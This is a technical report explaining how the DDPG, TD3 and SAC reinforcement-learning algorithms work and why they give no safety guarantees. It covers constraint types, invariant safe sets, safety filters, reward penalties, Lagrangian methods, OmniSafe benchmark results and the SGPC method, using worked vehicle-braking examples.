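# Safety in off-policy deep reinforcement learning: why DDPG and SAC give no guarantees, and what added safety modules can enforce

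## How DDPG and SAC learn, and what a safety guarantee says

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trial and error. It receives a numerical score for each action and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks encode that behaviour. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), twin delayed DDPG (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are widely used algorithms of this kind for continuous control, where an action is a real number such as a motor torque or a braking force. Researchers have used them to train simulated racing cars and real four-legged robots.

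All three algorithms maximise an average score, and none has a rule that excludes dangerous actions, during learning or afterwards. A common remedy leaves the algorithm unchanged and adds a component between it and the system. This component checks each action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. Authors call it a shield, a safety layer, a safety filter or run time assurance. This report uses "safety module" for all of these.

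### States, actions and returns

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced DDPG in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. They divide time into discrete steps. At each step, the controller observes the system's state s (for a car, its position and speed) and applies an action a, then receives a reward r as the system moves to its next state s′. In the racing simulator Torcs, their reward increased with the car's speed along the track, and a collision reduced it by 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy μ(s) gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy π(a | s) gives a probability distribution from which the controller draws an action.

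The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step on, with later rewards weighted less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the DDPG experiments, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The learner searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over the randomness in the system and the policy.

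Most of the work falls to an estimate of Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a deterministic policy this quantity satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)) ],

where E is the average over the system's possible responses. The equation also shows why old data stay useful. A recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) is a fact about the system, whichever policy chose a. The current policy enters only through μ(s′), and the algorithm can compute that afresh. Learning about one policy from data that other policies produced, often older versions of it, is off-policy learning. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) need new data for nearly every update, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, name as one cause of their poor sample efficiency.

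Off-policy algorithms store their transitions in a replay buffer. In the DDPG experiments, the buffer held up to a million transitions and dropped the oldest when full. For each update, the algorithm draws a small batch from the buffer at random, 64 transitions in the tasks with low-dimensional states. The draw is random partly because consecutive transitions in a run are very similar, while the usual training methods for neural networks assume independent samples.

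### One update cycle of DDPG

A program can compute Q for every action and take the best when there are only a few actions, but not when actions are continuous. Even a grid with three settings per joint gives a seven-joint arm 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and searching over unrestricted real values at every step would be too slow. DDPG therefore trains two networks, an actor that computes the action μ(s) and a critic that estimates Q(s, a). One cycle runs as follows.

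1. The actor computes μ(s), and the algorithm adds random exploration noise, so that a = μ(s) + noise. Without it a deterministic actor would never try an alternative. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that persists over several steps, because a brief random push hardly moves a body with inertia.
2. The system executes a, and the algorithm stores (s, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
3. The algorithm draws a batch from the buffer and computes for each transition the target y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)). Here Q′ and μ′ are slowly changing copies of the critic and the actor, known as target networks.
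4. The critic's weights change so as to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))² over the batch. Suppose r = 1 and the target networks value the next state at 50. Then y = 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, and if the critic's present estimate is 48, the update raises it.
5. The actor's weights change so that its output moves up the critic's gradient. The algorithm computes ∇ₐQ(s, a) at a = μ(s), the direction in which a small change of action raises the estimated return fastest, and carries it back into the actor's weights by the chain rule.
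6. The weights θ′ of the target networks move a small step towards the current weights θ: θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′, with τ = 0.001.

The slow copies keep the target in step 3 from shifting with every change to the critic. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning went very poorly in many environments without them. The actor update follows the slope of the critic and doesn't use measured rewards directly, so an error in the critic becomes an error in the policy.

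### What TD3 and SAC change

TD3 starts from that dependence on the critic. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed that DDPG's critic systematically overestimates returns. Any learned critic overestimates some actions and underestimates others, and an actor that follows its gradient drifts towards the overestimated ones. The inflated values then enter the next targets, so a bad action can get a high estimate that later updates reinforce.

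TD3 makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two estimates in the target. This can push estimates too low, which the paper considers far less harmful, since the actor avoids underrated actions and their errors spread less. TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, so that the critics can settle in between. And it smooths the target: it adds a little random noise to the target actor's action, clipped to a narrow range, so that a narrow, spurious peak in the critic has less influence. With ε for that noise, the target becomes

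y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, μ′(s′) + ε), Q₂′(s′, μ′(s′) + ε)).

Fujimoto and colleagues write that the minimum leads to "safer policy updates". They mean updates based on less noisy value estimates. The algorithm does not define any states that the system must avoid. A purely exploratory policy acts for the first 1,000 or 10,000 steps, depending on the task. After that, exploration still comes from noise added to the executed action.

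SAC replaces the deterministic actor with a stochastic one and maximises the sum of r + αH, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The weight α, called the temperature, sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. As α goes to zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary sum of rewards. The entropy bonus encourages the policy to keep trying different actions while still dropping the clearly poor ones.

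The target in SAC follows from this objective. The algorithm draws a next action a′ from the current policy and computes

y = r + γ[ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ].

An unlikely action has a large negative log-probability, which raises the target. Training adjusts the actor's weights to reduce the average of α log π(a | s) − Q(s, a). The Q term moves probability towards actions with high estimated return, while the log-probability term keeps the distribution from collapsing onto one of them. The policy network computes its action from the state and a random input, so the critic's gradient can flow back through the action into the actor, much as in DDPG.

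The original SAC also had a separate network for the value of a state. Haarnoja and colleagues dropped it in a revision, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which tunes α automatically. It raises α when the policy's average entropy falls below a chosen level and lowers α when the entropy exceeds that level. This revised version is the form in common use, and *SACn* (2025) lists its five networks as one policy, two critics and two target critics.

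| | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Deterministic | Deterministic | Stochastic |
| Critics | One | Two, smaller estimate counts | Two, smaller estimate counts |
| Addition to the target | None | Clipped noise on the next action | Entropy bonus with weight α |
| Actor updates | With every critic update | With every second critic update | With every critic update |
| Source of exploration | Noise added to the action | Noise added to the action | The policy's own randomness |

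### Three strengths of safety statement

A safety guarantee defines a failure set, the states that the system should avoid, such as a collision or an overspeed, and limits how often, or with what probability, a run may enter that set. These limits vary greatly in strength.

The weakest is the expected-cost constraint. The designer assigns a cost c to undesirable states or actions and requires that the average accumulated cost stay within a budget d:

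E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d.

Reinforcement learning under such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process. The limit applies to an average, so single runs may exceed it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the limit is an average of 10 steps per run in a forbidden zone. A policy that spends 10 steps there on every run meets the limit, and so does one that stays out on 99 of every 100 runs and spends 1,000 steps inside on the other. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to this formulation for safety-critical systems because it can permit rare catastrophic failures.

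A chance constraint limits the probability of failure itself by requiring that a run avoid the failure set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. Many good runs can no longer offset the severity of one failure, but failures remain possible and their number grows with use. If δ = 0.001 and runs fail independently at exactly that rate, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is about 63%. The guarantee also depends on whether δ applies to a run or to a step. A failure probability of 0.001 at each of 500 independent steps gives a failure probability of about 39% over the run.

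The all-time constraint requires that no run ever enter the failure set:

Pr[ sₜ is outside the failure set for all t ] = 1.

Oh and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of the constrained problem, with a budget of zero. All-time guarantees require the assumption that disturbances are bounded. If a gust of wind could have any strength, however improbable, there may be no action that is certain to lead to a harmless next state, and then only a chance constraint is achievable.

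Whether a safety statement covers training, deployment or both depends on which policies it applies to, and the formula alone doesn't specify that. An expected-cost constraint usually applies to the policy that training should produce, so it covers deployment. Earlier policies may exceed the cost limit unless the method imposes it on each of them. A chance constraint can cover either phase or both. In one line of work that Oh and colleagues survey, a predictive controller uses a learned model of the system to keep exploration safe with high probability, so the constraint covers training. An all-time constraint covers both phases when a safety module that can enforce it checks every action in both. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, reserve the term "provably safe" for methods whose hard guarantees span training and deployment.

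### Why staying out of the failure set is not enough

A vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 8 m away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The stopping distance at speed v and maximum braking b is v²/(2b), which here is 100/10 = 10 m. The vehicle has not hit anything, so its state is outside the failure set, but no action can prevent a collision. Even under full braking, it hits the wall 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. A module that tested only for collisions would have approved every action until the vehicle hit the wall.

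An all-time guarantee therefore needs a smaller set than the states that have not failed yet. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a set of states as control invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. An invariant safe set has this property and contains no failure state. For the vehicle, with d for its distance from the wall, one such set consists of all states with

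d ≥ v²/10.

A vehicle that begins inside the set can stay inside by braking fully until it stands still, because the distance it covers while braking equals the reduction in the distance it still needs to stop. For closed sets in general, Wang and colleagues use a theorem from Nagumo that reduces the check to the boundary. At every boundary point, some available action must move the state inwards or along the boundary. Full braking meets this condition by moving the state along the boundary.

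This is also the largest invariant safe set for the vehicle, because outside it even the strongest braking can't stop the vehicle in time. A designer who assumes braking of only 3 m/s² gets a smaller, more cautious invariant set, d ≥ v²/6, which requires 16.7 m at 10 m/s instead of 10 m. Few systems have such a short formula. Wang and colleagues compute the largest safe set numerically for a car model with five state variables on a race track.

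### The safety module

A safety module is a map φ that takes the state and the proposed action and returns the executed action:

a_executed = φ(s, a_proposed).

The proposed action is the actor's output plus any exploration noise. The noise is added before the safety check because adding it afterward could make the checked action unsafe. The executed action is the one sent to the system, and an intervention is a step where the executed action differs from the proposed one.

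Wang and colleagues divide such a module into a monitor that tests whether the proposed action preserves safety, an intervention scheme that replaces the action if it fails the test, and a fallback policy that can keep the system in the safe set. Suppose the vehicle is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and the actor proposes to hold the speed. One step later the vehicle would be 9.5 m from the wall and need 10 m to stop, so the proposal fails the test. The fallback policy is full braking, which can still stop the vehicle before it reaches the wall.

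The module can intervene in several ways. A switching rule applies the fallback action outright, here braking at 5 m/s². A projection rule selects the safe action closest to the proposed one, which in this state is braking at about 2.5 m/s². Switching is simple, but Wang and colleagues warn of erratic, chattering control when the actor keeps driving towards the boundary of the safe set. Projection gives smoother corrections but requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) describes another scheme, which mixes the proposed command with a braking command at a fixed ratio once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. For the vehicle approaching the wall, the threshold would have to lie well inside the safe set, because only full braking is safe on the boundary.

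*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes value-based monitors from rollout-based ones. A value-based monitor evaluates a function of the state and possibly the action, such as d − v²/10. A rollout-based monitor simulates the system forward to check whether the fallback policy would still avoid failure.

A module is valid if it always keeps the system safe. Given an invariant safe set, this holds if, from any state in the set and for any proposed action, the executed action leads only to states in the set. By induction, a system that starts in the set then stays in it. The proof places no condition on the actor, so it applies to a network with random weights as well as to the trained policy. It does require the system to start inside the set, so no module can help the vehicle 8 m from the wall.

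A module that brakes fully at every step is valid, even though it keeps the vehicle from making progress. A perfect module is valid and also intervenes only when necessary. Oh and colleagues define this using the largest invariant safe set. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in that set, and a perfect module must return a safe action for every proposal and leave every safe proposal unchanged. Any safe action may replace an unsafe one, so in the example the module could brake at either 2.5 m/s² or 5 m/s². Oh and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, training behind a perfect module does not reduce final performance.

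There is a wide range of modules between the one that always brakes and the perfect one. The vehicle module that assumes braking of only 3 m/s² is valid but not perfect. At 10 m/s it intervenes at distances between 10 and 16.7 m, where the vehicle could still wait and brake harder later. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares modules by the set of states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. A module with a larger set intervenes less often while keeping its guarantee.

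A module's validity depends on the model behind its safe set. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A module built for 5 m/s² would let the vehicle get as close as 10 m to the wall at that speed before braking fully, and the vehicle would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

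## Why DDPG and SAC score well without being guaranteed safe

Without a safety module, every action the actor proposes reaches the system unchanged, so any protection against dangerous actions has to come from training. The papers that introduced DDPG, TD3 and SAC judged training by the return, which does not measure safety.

### What the original papers measured

Lillicrap and colleagues tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, striking a puck with a robot arm and several forms of legged running. They scaled returns so that a policy choosing actions uniformly at random scores 0 and a planner with full access to the simulated physics scores 1. Averaged over five training runs, DDPG scored 0.90 on a running cheetah and 0.71 on a two-legged walker. Its best walker run scored 1.57, easily beating the planner. Fujimoto and colleagues report that TD3 outperformed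 earlier algorithms on all seven OpenAI Gym tasks they tested. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC outperformed earlier methods on a range of benchmarks, including a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions, a size at which DDPG typically struggles.

In the DDPG tasks, a walker that fell lost reward and its episode ended early, and the Torcs reward included a penalty for collisions. But the return adds speed, control effort and penalties into one number, so you can't tell from it how many failures occurred. A walker with a score of 0.71 may walk slowly and almost never fall, or walk fast and fall more often.

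### The objective contains no constraint

None of the three objectives includes a second quantity that must stay below a limit. A failure affects them only by reducing the reward, and other rewards can outweigh that loss.

Suppose a faster line through a bend in Torcs earns an extra 0.02 per step for 100 steps and ends in a collision. With γ = 0.99, the extra speed adds about 1.27 to the return at the start of the bend, while the collision penalty of 1, which comes 100 steps later, subtracts only 0.37. The colliding line has the higher return, so a learner that adopts it has solved its optimization problem correctly. Discounting reduces a penalty 500 steps ahead to less than 1% of its nominal value.

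SAC's entropy bonus also discourages caution. Ignoring action bounds, doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy raises its entropy by about 0.69 per action dimension. Doubling it in one dimension therefore increases SAC's objective whenever this lowers the expected return by less than about 0.69α. In a state where only a narrow range of actions is safe, the policy stays narrow only if the critic has learned how much the other actions lower the return.

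### Exploration tries unsafe actions

A critic learns to assign low values to actions that lead to collisions by training on stored transitions that contain collisions. Until the replay buffer contains a collision, the data do not distinguish an action that leads to a crash from a harmless one that earns the same immediate reward. DDPG and SAC therefore need some failures in their training data to learn to avoid them.

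The agent encounters these failures through exploration, which does not account for their consequences. In the DDPG experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of just under 0.4 on an action scale from −1 to 1, so it shifted each action component by more than 0.4 over a quarter of the time. The noise was equally strong in every state, including those close to failure. SAC's policy can become less random in dangerous states, but only after the critic has learned that they are dangerous.

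Later training does not remove the problem, because each update changes the actor's weights, and a policy that handled a state correctly may handle it wrongly a few thousand updates later. Neither DDPG nor SAC checks for this before executing an action.

### The critic errs where data are thin

Fujimoto and colleagues prove the overestimation in DDPG's critic for deterministic actors in general. Let Q be the true expected return and Q̂ the critic's estimate. From the same starting weights, a small step along the gradient of Q̂ leads to a policy μ₁, and an equally long step along the gradient of Q leads to a policy μ₂. Each step is the best one for its own function, so for small enough steps

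E[Q̂(s, μ₁(s))] ≥ E[Q̂(s, μ₂(s))] and E[Q(s, μ₂(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, μ₁(s))].

If the critic does not undervalue μ₂ on average, then E[Q̂(s, μ₂(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, μ₂(s))], and the three inequalities combine to

E[Q̂(s, μ₁(s))] ≥ E[Q(s, μ₁(s))].

DDPG uses the gradient of Q̂, so it adopts policy μ₁, whose value the critic overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues also measured this effect on two simulated locomotion tasks by comparing DDPG's average value estimate over 10,000 states with the average return of 1,000 episodes. They found a clear overestimate.

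Small errors in the critic accumulate through the targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that is too optimistic by 0.1 at every step overestimates the return by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Each update reduces the error only for the transitions in its batch, and Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a smaller error elsewhere. Once a policy performs well, near-failures are rare in the buffer, so the critic's estimates for them depend largely on extrapolation from other states.

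Critics can also underestimate the return. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared critics' estimates with measured returns in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with obstacles. SAC and TD3, which both use the smaller of two estimates, underestimated the return in every task with the Point and Car robots. With the four-legged Doggo robot, the direction of the error varied.

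Underestimating values does not by itself make the actor's choices safer. If the critic's estimate is 20 too low for every action in a state, its slope does not change and the actor makes the same choice. For the vehicle approaching a wall, the critic must rank braking above holding speed, and none of the three algorithms bounds the error in that comparison.

### What the convergence proofs cover

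Haarnoja and colleagues prove that repeated policy evaluation and improvement converge to the best policy in the chosen class, for an objective that includes entropy. The proof requires a finite set of actions, and the exact procedure requires a table with a separate value for each state and action. SAC uses neural networks instead of the table and stops each step long before it converges. The convergence proof for TD3's pair of critics also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions. Lillicrap and colleagues state that DDPG loses any convergence guarantee when it uses non-linear function approximators such as neural networks.

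A stronger convergence theorem would not guarantee safety, because it would concern the same objective. In the Torcs example, an algorithm guaranteed to converge would be certain to find the racing line that collides.

### Averages and worst runs

Suppose one policy earns a return of 950 in every episode, while another earns 1,000 in 98 of every 100 episodes and crashes in the other two with a return of 0. The second has the higher average, 980, so it would score better under the objectives of all three algorithms.

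Results also vary between training runs. In Torcs, DDPG's average over five runs was −393, and its best run scored 1,840. Some runs learned to complete a circuit of the track, while others failed to learn a sensible policy. Haarnoja and colleagues found that SAC's performance varied much less between runs. This consistency makes a new run's average score easier to predict, but it does not limit how badly a run's worst episode can go.

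### Random actions over a million steps

For SAC, a short calculation rules out an all-time guarantee. Its actor usually computes an action component as

a = tanh(m(s) + σ(s)ξ),

where the network supplies the mean m and the standard deviation σ, and ξ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The function tanh squashes the result into the range between −1 and 1. A normal distribution gives positive probability to every interval on the real line, and tanh maps the whole line onto the allowed range without gaps. Every open set of actions therefore has positive probability, including any open set of actions that leads to failure.

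The vehicle with maximum braking of 5 m/s² is now 11 m from the wall, travelling at 10 m/s, and chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds. An action of −1 means full braking, 0 means constant speed and 1 means full acceleration. If the vehicle holds its speed for one step, it reaches the last point from which full braking can stop it. If it accelerates at all during that step, it can no longer avoid a collision. If SAC has learned this state well, it might have m = −1.9 and σ = 0.4. Its typical action is then −0.96, close to full braking. It accelerates only if ξ exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million.

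If every step carried such a chance of failure, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in a million steps would be

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%.

At ten actions per second, a million steps take about 28 hours. After ten million steps, or less than 12 days, the probability of failure exceeds 99.99%. A real vehicle doesn't spend all its time 11 m from a wall, so its average risk per step would be lower and failure would take longer to become likely. The probability still rises towards 1 if the vehicle keeps returning to such states.

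After training, a user can switch off the randomness and execute only tanh(m(s)), which practitioners call the mean action. In the state above, this action is always −0.96, so the argument from unlikely draws no longer applies. But the mean action is safe only if m(s) has a suitable value in every state the system can reach. Training adjusts m on batches of stored states, which gives no guarantee for other states. The same is true of a DDPG or TD3 actor without exploration noise. SAC's critic also learned the value of the random policy, so SAC has neither an estimate of the deterministic policy's return nor a bound on its failures.

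### What failure-free tests establish

Testing can replace some of the missing proof. Suppose that a fixed policy fails in each episode with an unknown probability p and that it completes N independent test episodes without a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, one excludes the values of p for which that chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

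since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean episodes the bound is 1%, which still allows ten crashes in every 1,000 uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 clean ones.

The SAC example shows how much testing it takes to confirm that a risk is small. A failure probability of one in a million per step amounts to about 0.1% in an episode of 1,000 steps. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher takes 3,000 episodes without a failure, or three million steps. The result applies only to the policy tested, so it doesn't cover the network after further training. The test conditions must also match those of use, and wrong sensor readings, for example, would break that match.

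### Penalties in the reward

The simplest remedy within training subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − wc,

where c is the cost of the step, for instance 1 for contact with an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and w is a fixed weight. DDPG, TD3 and SAC can maximise r′ without any change. The Torcs reward already had this form, with w = 1.

The weight w is the amount subtracted from the return for each failure. If a risky action gains G in return and leads to a failure with probability p, it raises the expected return whenever G exceeds pw. With w = 100 and p = 0.001, the expected penalty is 0.1, so the learner takes the risk for a gain of 0.2. A weight of 1,000 would deter it, but the learner would still take a risk of one in 100,000 for a gain of 0.02. For every finite weight, some small risk still raises the expected return. The designer must also choose w before training, without knowing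 which risks the policy will learn to take.

Raising the penalty weight can make an agent worse at its task. Markowitz and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 in the Safety Gym tasks with the most obstacles. The robots had 1,000 steps to reach goals, press buttons or push a box as often as possible, and each contact with an obstacle reduced the reward by a fixed amount. The researchers tested two penalty weights, one twice as large as the other, with five training runs for each setting. SAC and TD3 generally failed to perform adequately, and they did worse with the larger weight. Both algorithms collected rewards well only when the penalty was close to zero.

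Markowitz and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in the critic that affect rewards and penalties unequally. Early in training, a clumsy robot can lower its costs more easily than it can reach goals, for instance by moving less. If the critic overweights the cost term, the actor learns to avoid costs and succeeds too rarely to correct the critic's estimate. Across 24 combinations of robot, task and penalty, SAC and TD3 did well only where their early balance of costs and rewards was similar to that of a more successful algorithm.

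That algorithm, OPAC², changes the actor update. It draws an action from its policy and makes that action more probable if its estimated return exceeds the average for that state, so it depends less on the exact shape of the critic than an update that follows the critic's slope. OPAC² earned much higher rewards than SAC and TD3 with somewhat higher costs, so it balanced the two better but did not cause fewer contacts. Resetting all networks every 200,000 steps, while keeping the replay buffer, also helped SAC and TD3. On a physical robot, each reset would bring back an untrained policy and its accidents. Markowitz and colleagues warn against resets where the cumulative cost matters.

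### The Lagrangian method

A designer may find it easier to specify an acceptable amount of cost than a price for it. The Lagrangian method starts from such a limit and adjusts the price during training. Let J_r(π) be the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) its expected accumulated cost. The problem is to maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, the expected-cost constraint. The method combines both parts in one function,

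L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. It looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises this maximum. If the policy exceeds the limit, a larger λ lowers L, so λ should rise. If the cost is below the limit, λ should fall, though never below zero.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe how off-policy algorithms carry this out. With DDPG as the base, one cycle runs as follows.

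1. The system executes an action, and the algorithm stores the cost c together with the usual transition.
2. The algorithm trains a reward critic Q_r as before and a cost critic Q_c in the same way, with c in place of r.
3. The actor's weights change so as to reduce the batch average of −Q_r(s, μ(s)) + λQ_c(s, μ(s)).
4. The multiplier changes in proportion to the violation: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is an estimate of the current cost and η a small step size.

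Suppose d = 25, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.10. An estimated cost of 225 raises λ to 0.30, and the actor gives up three times as much return to avoid a unit of cost. If the cost then falls to 5, the next update lowers λ to 0.28.

The same additions turn TD3 into its Lagrangian version. In the Lagrangian version of SAC, the actor reduces the average of

α log π(a | s) − min(Q_r1(s, a), Q_r2(s, a)) + λQ_c(s, a).

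Taking the minimum of two reward critics guards against overestimating rewards, but the single cost critic has no similar check, so an actor trained to lower Q_c will drift towards actions whose cost that critic underestimates. In experiments by Markowitz and colleagues, adding a second cost critic improved constrained SAC and TD3 in every task where they tried it.

Implementations differ in how they estimate the cost in step 4. Markowitz and colleagues use the average cost measured in the latest stretch of training. Liu and colleagues' formula uses the cost critic's output on states from the replay buffer, so errors in the critic also affect the multiplier. That output is a discounted sum, whereas benchmarks use the undiscounted total for an episode. At γ = 0.99, a steady cost of 0.25 per step has a discounted sum of 25 but adds up to 250 over 1,000 steps, so a limit on one does not enforce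 the same limit on the other.

Even with a perfect estimate, an expected-cost constraint controls only the average cost. A cost of 1 in every episode changes λ by the same amount as a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100.

Setting d = 0 would formally exclude every violation. But because no policy has a negative cost, the multiplier could never fall, and it would keep rising as long as any violation occurred. The growing penalty weight would make learning harder. Even a measured cost of zero would come from a finite number of episodes, so, like any other test without violations, it would not prove that the policy is safe.

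The constraint also gives little protection during training. The multiplier usually starts at or near zero, so at first the algorithm is plain DDPG, TD3 or SAC. In the constrained Safety Gym runs of Markowitz and colleagues, reward rose steeply while the multiplier was small, dipped as it grew and then recovered. Their constrained SAC, TD3 and OPAC² all reached the target cost by the end, but the target was half the cost of an agent trained without regard to obstacles, so it still allowed many contacts with them. Markowitz and colleagues state that they do not consider safety during training.

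### Returns and costs in the OmniSafe benchmark

*Off-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page from the OmniSafe software library, reports return and cost for the plain algorithms and their Lagrangian versions on ten tasks. Six of these reward a simulated body for moving and assign a cost of 1 to each step above a speed limit. In the other four, a small robot navigates in two dimensions and incurs costs for entering forbidden areas. The Lagrangian versions were trained with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives mean return, then mean cost, for six of the ten tasks.

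| Task | DDPG | DDPG, Lagrangian | TD3 | TD3, Lagrangian | SAC | SAC, Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 861 / 235 | 1,271 / 33 | 5,247 / 913 | 1,944 / 63 | 5,456 / 943 | 1,897 / 6 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,377 / 981 | 2,743 / 0.3 | 11,246 / 981 | 2,741 / 10 | 11,489 / 982 | 2,834 / 0 |
| Humanoid | 1,537 / 49 | 2,060 / 20 | 5,798 / 255 | 5,752 / 11 | 6,040 / 41 | 5,940 / 18 |
| Walker2d | 1,912 / 318 | 2,239 / 33 | 3,035 / 606 | 2,996 / 23 | 4,419 / 878 | 2,676 / 31 |
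| CarGoal1 | 37.0 / 57 | 22.8 / 17 | 36.3 / 70 | 7.3 / 34 | 35.7 / 55 | 10.8 / 23 |
| PointGoal1 | 25.6 / 42 | 17.2 / 20 | 27.3 / 51 | 25.3 / 28 | 27.0 / 68 | 21.5 / 19 |

Each of the three plain algorithms had a mean cost above 25 on all ten tasks. On HalfCheetah, they broke the speed limit at about 98% of steps. Their reward grows with speed and did not include the cost, so they were not trained to slow down.

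The Lagrangian versions cut the cost sharply, but their effect on return varied by task. SAC lost three quarters of its return on HalfCheetah but under 2% on Humanoid. DDPG's return rose on Ant, Humanoid and Walker2d, where the plain version had learned poorly. The worst tradeoff in the table is TD3 on CarGoal1, which lost four fifths of its return and still exceeded the limit.

Eight of the 30 Lagrangian averages are above the limit of 25, four from TD3, three from DDPG and one from SAC. The standard deviations show that many of the other 22 averages also include violations. On Hopper, a one-legged hopping task, Lagrangian DDPG had a mean cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 21. Costs can't be negative, so with that mean and standard deviation, at least one result must be above 25. In 14 of the 22 cases, the mean is less than one standard deviation below the limit.

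A low cost can also be a sign of poor learning. After a million steps on Humanoid, the algorithms caused no violations, and OmniSafe suggests that the simulated body may not yet have learned to run. The benchmark therefore reports Humanoid results after three million steps, when all three plain algorithms exceed the limit.

### Oscillating multipliers and SGPC

The multiplier update causes part of the difficulty. Suppose that speeding gains 0.5 in reward per step and has a cost of 1. While λ is below 0.5, the policy does best by speeding at every step, and the cost per episode is 1,000. Once λ is above 0.5, it does best by never speeding, and the cost is 0. With a limit of 25, the multiplier rises in the first case and falls in the second, so it keeps crossing 0.5 and the policy alternates between always speeding and never speeding. Neural networks respond less abruptly, but Liu and colleagues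 describe the same cycle. When the policy enters the permitted region, the multiplier falls, the reward term counts for more and the policy moves out again. They suggest that the reward critic may also contribute, because it has learned mostly from states outside the permitted region or near its edge, so its estimates inside may be unreliable.

An older remedy replaces the simple update with a PID controller, which responds to the current violation and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. This did not improve compliance overall in OmniSafe's results, where the PID versions exceeded the limit in 11 of 30 cases, compared with eight for the simple update.

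Liu and colleagues propose a safety-guiding policy constraint, SGPC, which acts on the actor update. For each state in the batch, the algorithm takes the actor's current action a and draws a number of small random changes Δ, 15 for locomotion tasks and 63 for navigation tasks. From these and Δ = 0, it selects the change that minimises

0.1‖Δ‖₁ + max(0, Q_c(s, a + Δ) − d),

where ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in the action's components. The second term is the predicted excess over the cost limit, which the algorithm also corrects for the cost critic's average error. If the prediction for a is within the limit, the best choice is Δ = 0. Otherwise the algorithm looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost, and an extra term in the actor's loss pulls the actor towards it. This term has its own multiplier, which rises whenever Δ is not zero and never falls. The pull therefore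 returns at full strength if the policy leaves the permitted region again.

The experiments covered eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. Each trained network completed 100 test episodes. Lagrangian SAC and TD3 had mean costs above the limit in seven of the 16 combinations of algorithm and task. With SGPC, all 16 mean costs were below the limit, and the highest was 15.6. SAC's return on Walker2d rose from 921 to 2,831, while its cost fell from 27 to 1.5. On two of the three navigation tasks, SAC with SGPC had a slightly lower return than Lagrangian SAC.

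The safety of a trained network can vary widely between runs of the same algorithm. In one baseline result, Lagrangian SAC had a mean cost of 195 on HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 389. These figures would fit four networks with almost no cost and a fifth that broke the speed limit at nearly every step. Liu and colleagues used OmniSafe's code, yet OmniSafe reports a cost of 0.00 for the same algorithm on the same task.

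Tighter limits widened the gap between the methods. With a limit of 5, Lagrangian TD3 had a mean cost of 390 on Hopper, and TD3 with SGPC had 0.5. But SGPC's success varies with its settings. When Liu and colleagues gave SAC 64 candidate changes on Hopper instead of 16 (both counts include Δ = 0), its mean cost rose from 4 to 42, above the limit of 25.

Single episodes could also exceed the limit even when the average was below it. On PointGoal1, SAC with SGPC had a mean cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. On HalfCheetah its mean cost was 0.0, but even if a single network completes 100 episodes without a violation, up to 3% of its later episodes could still contain one.

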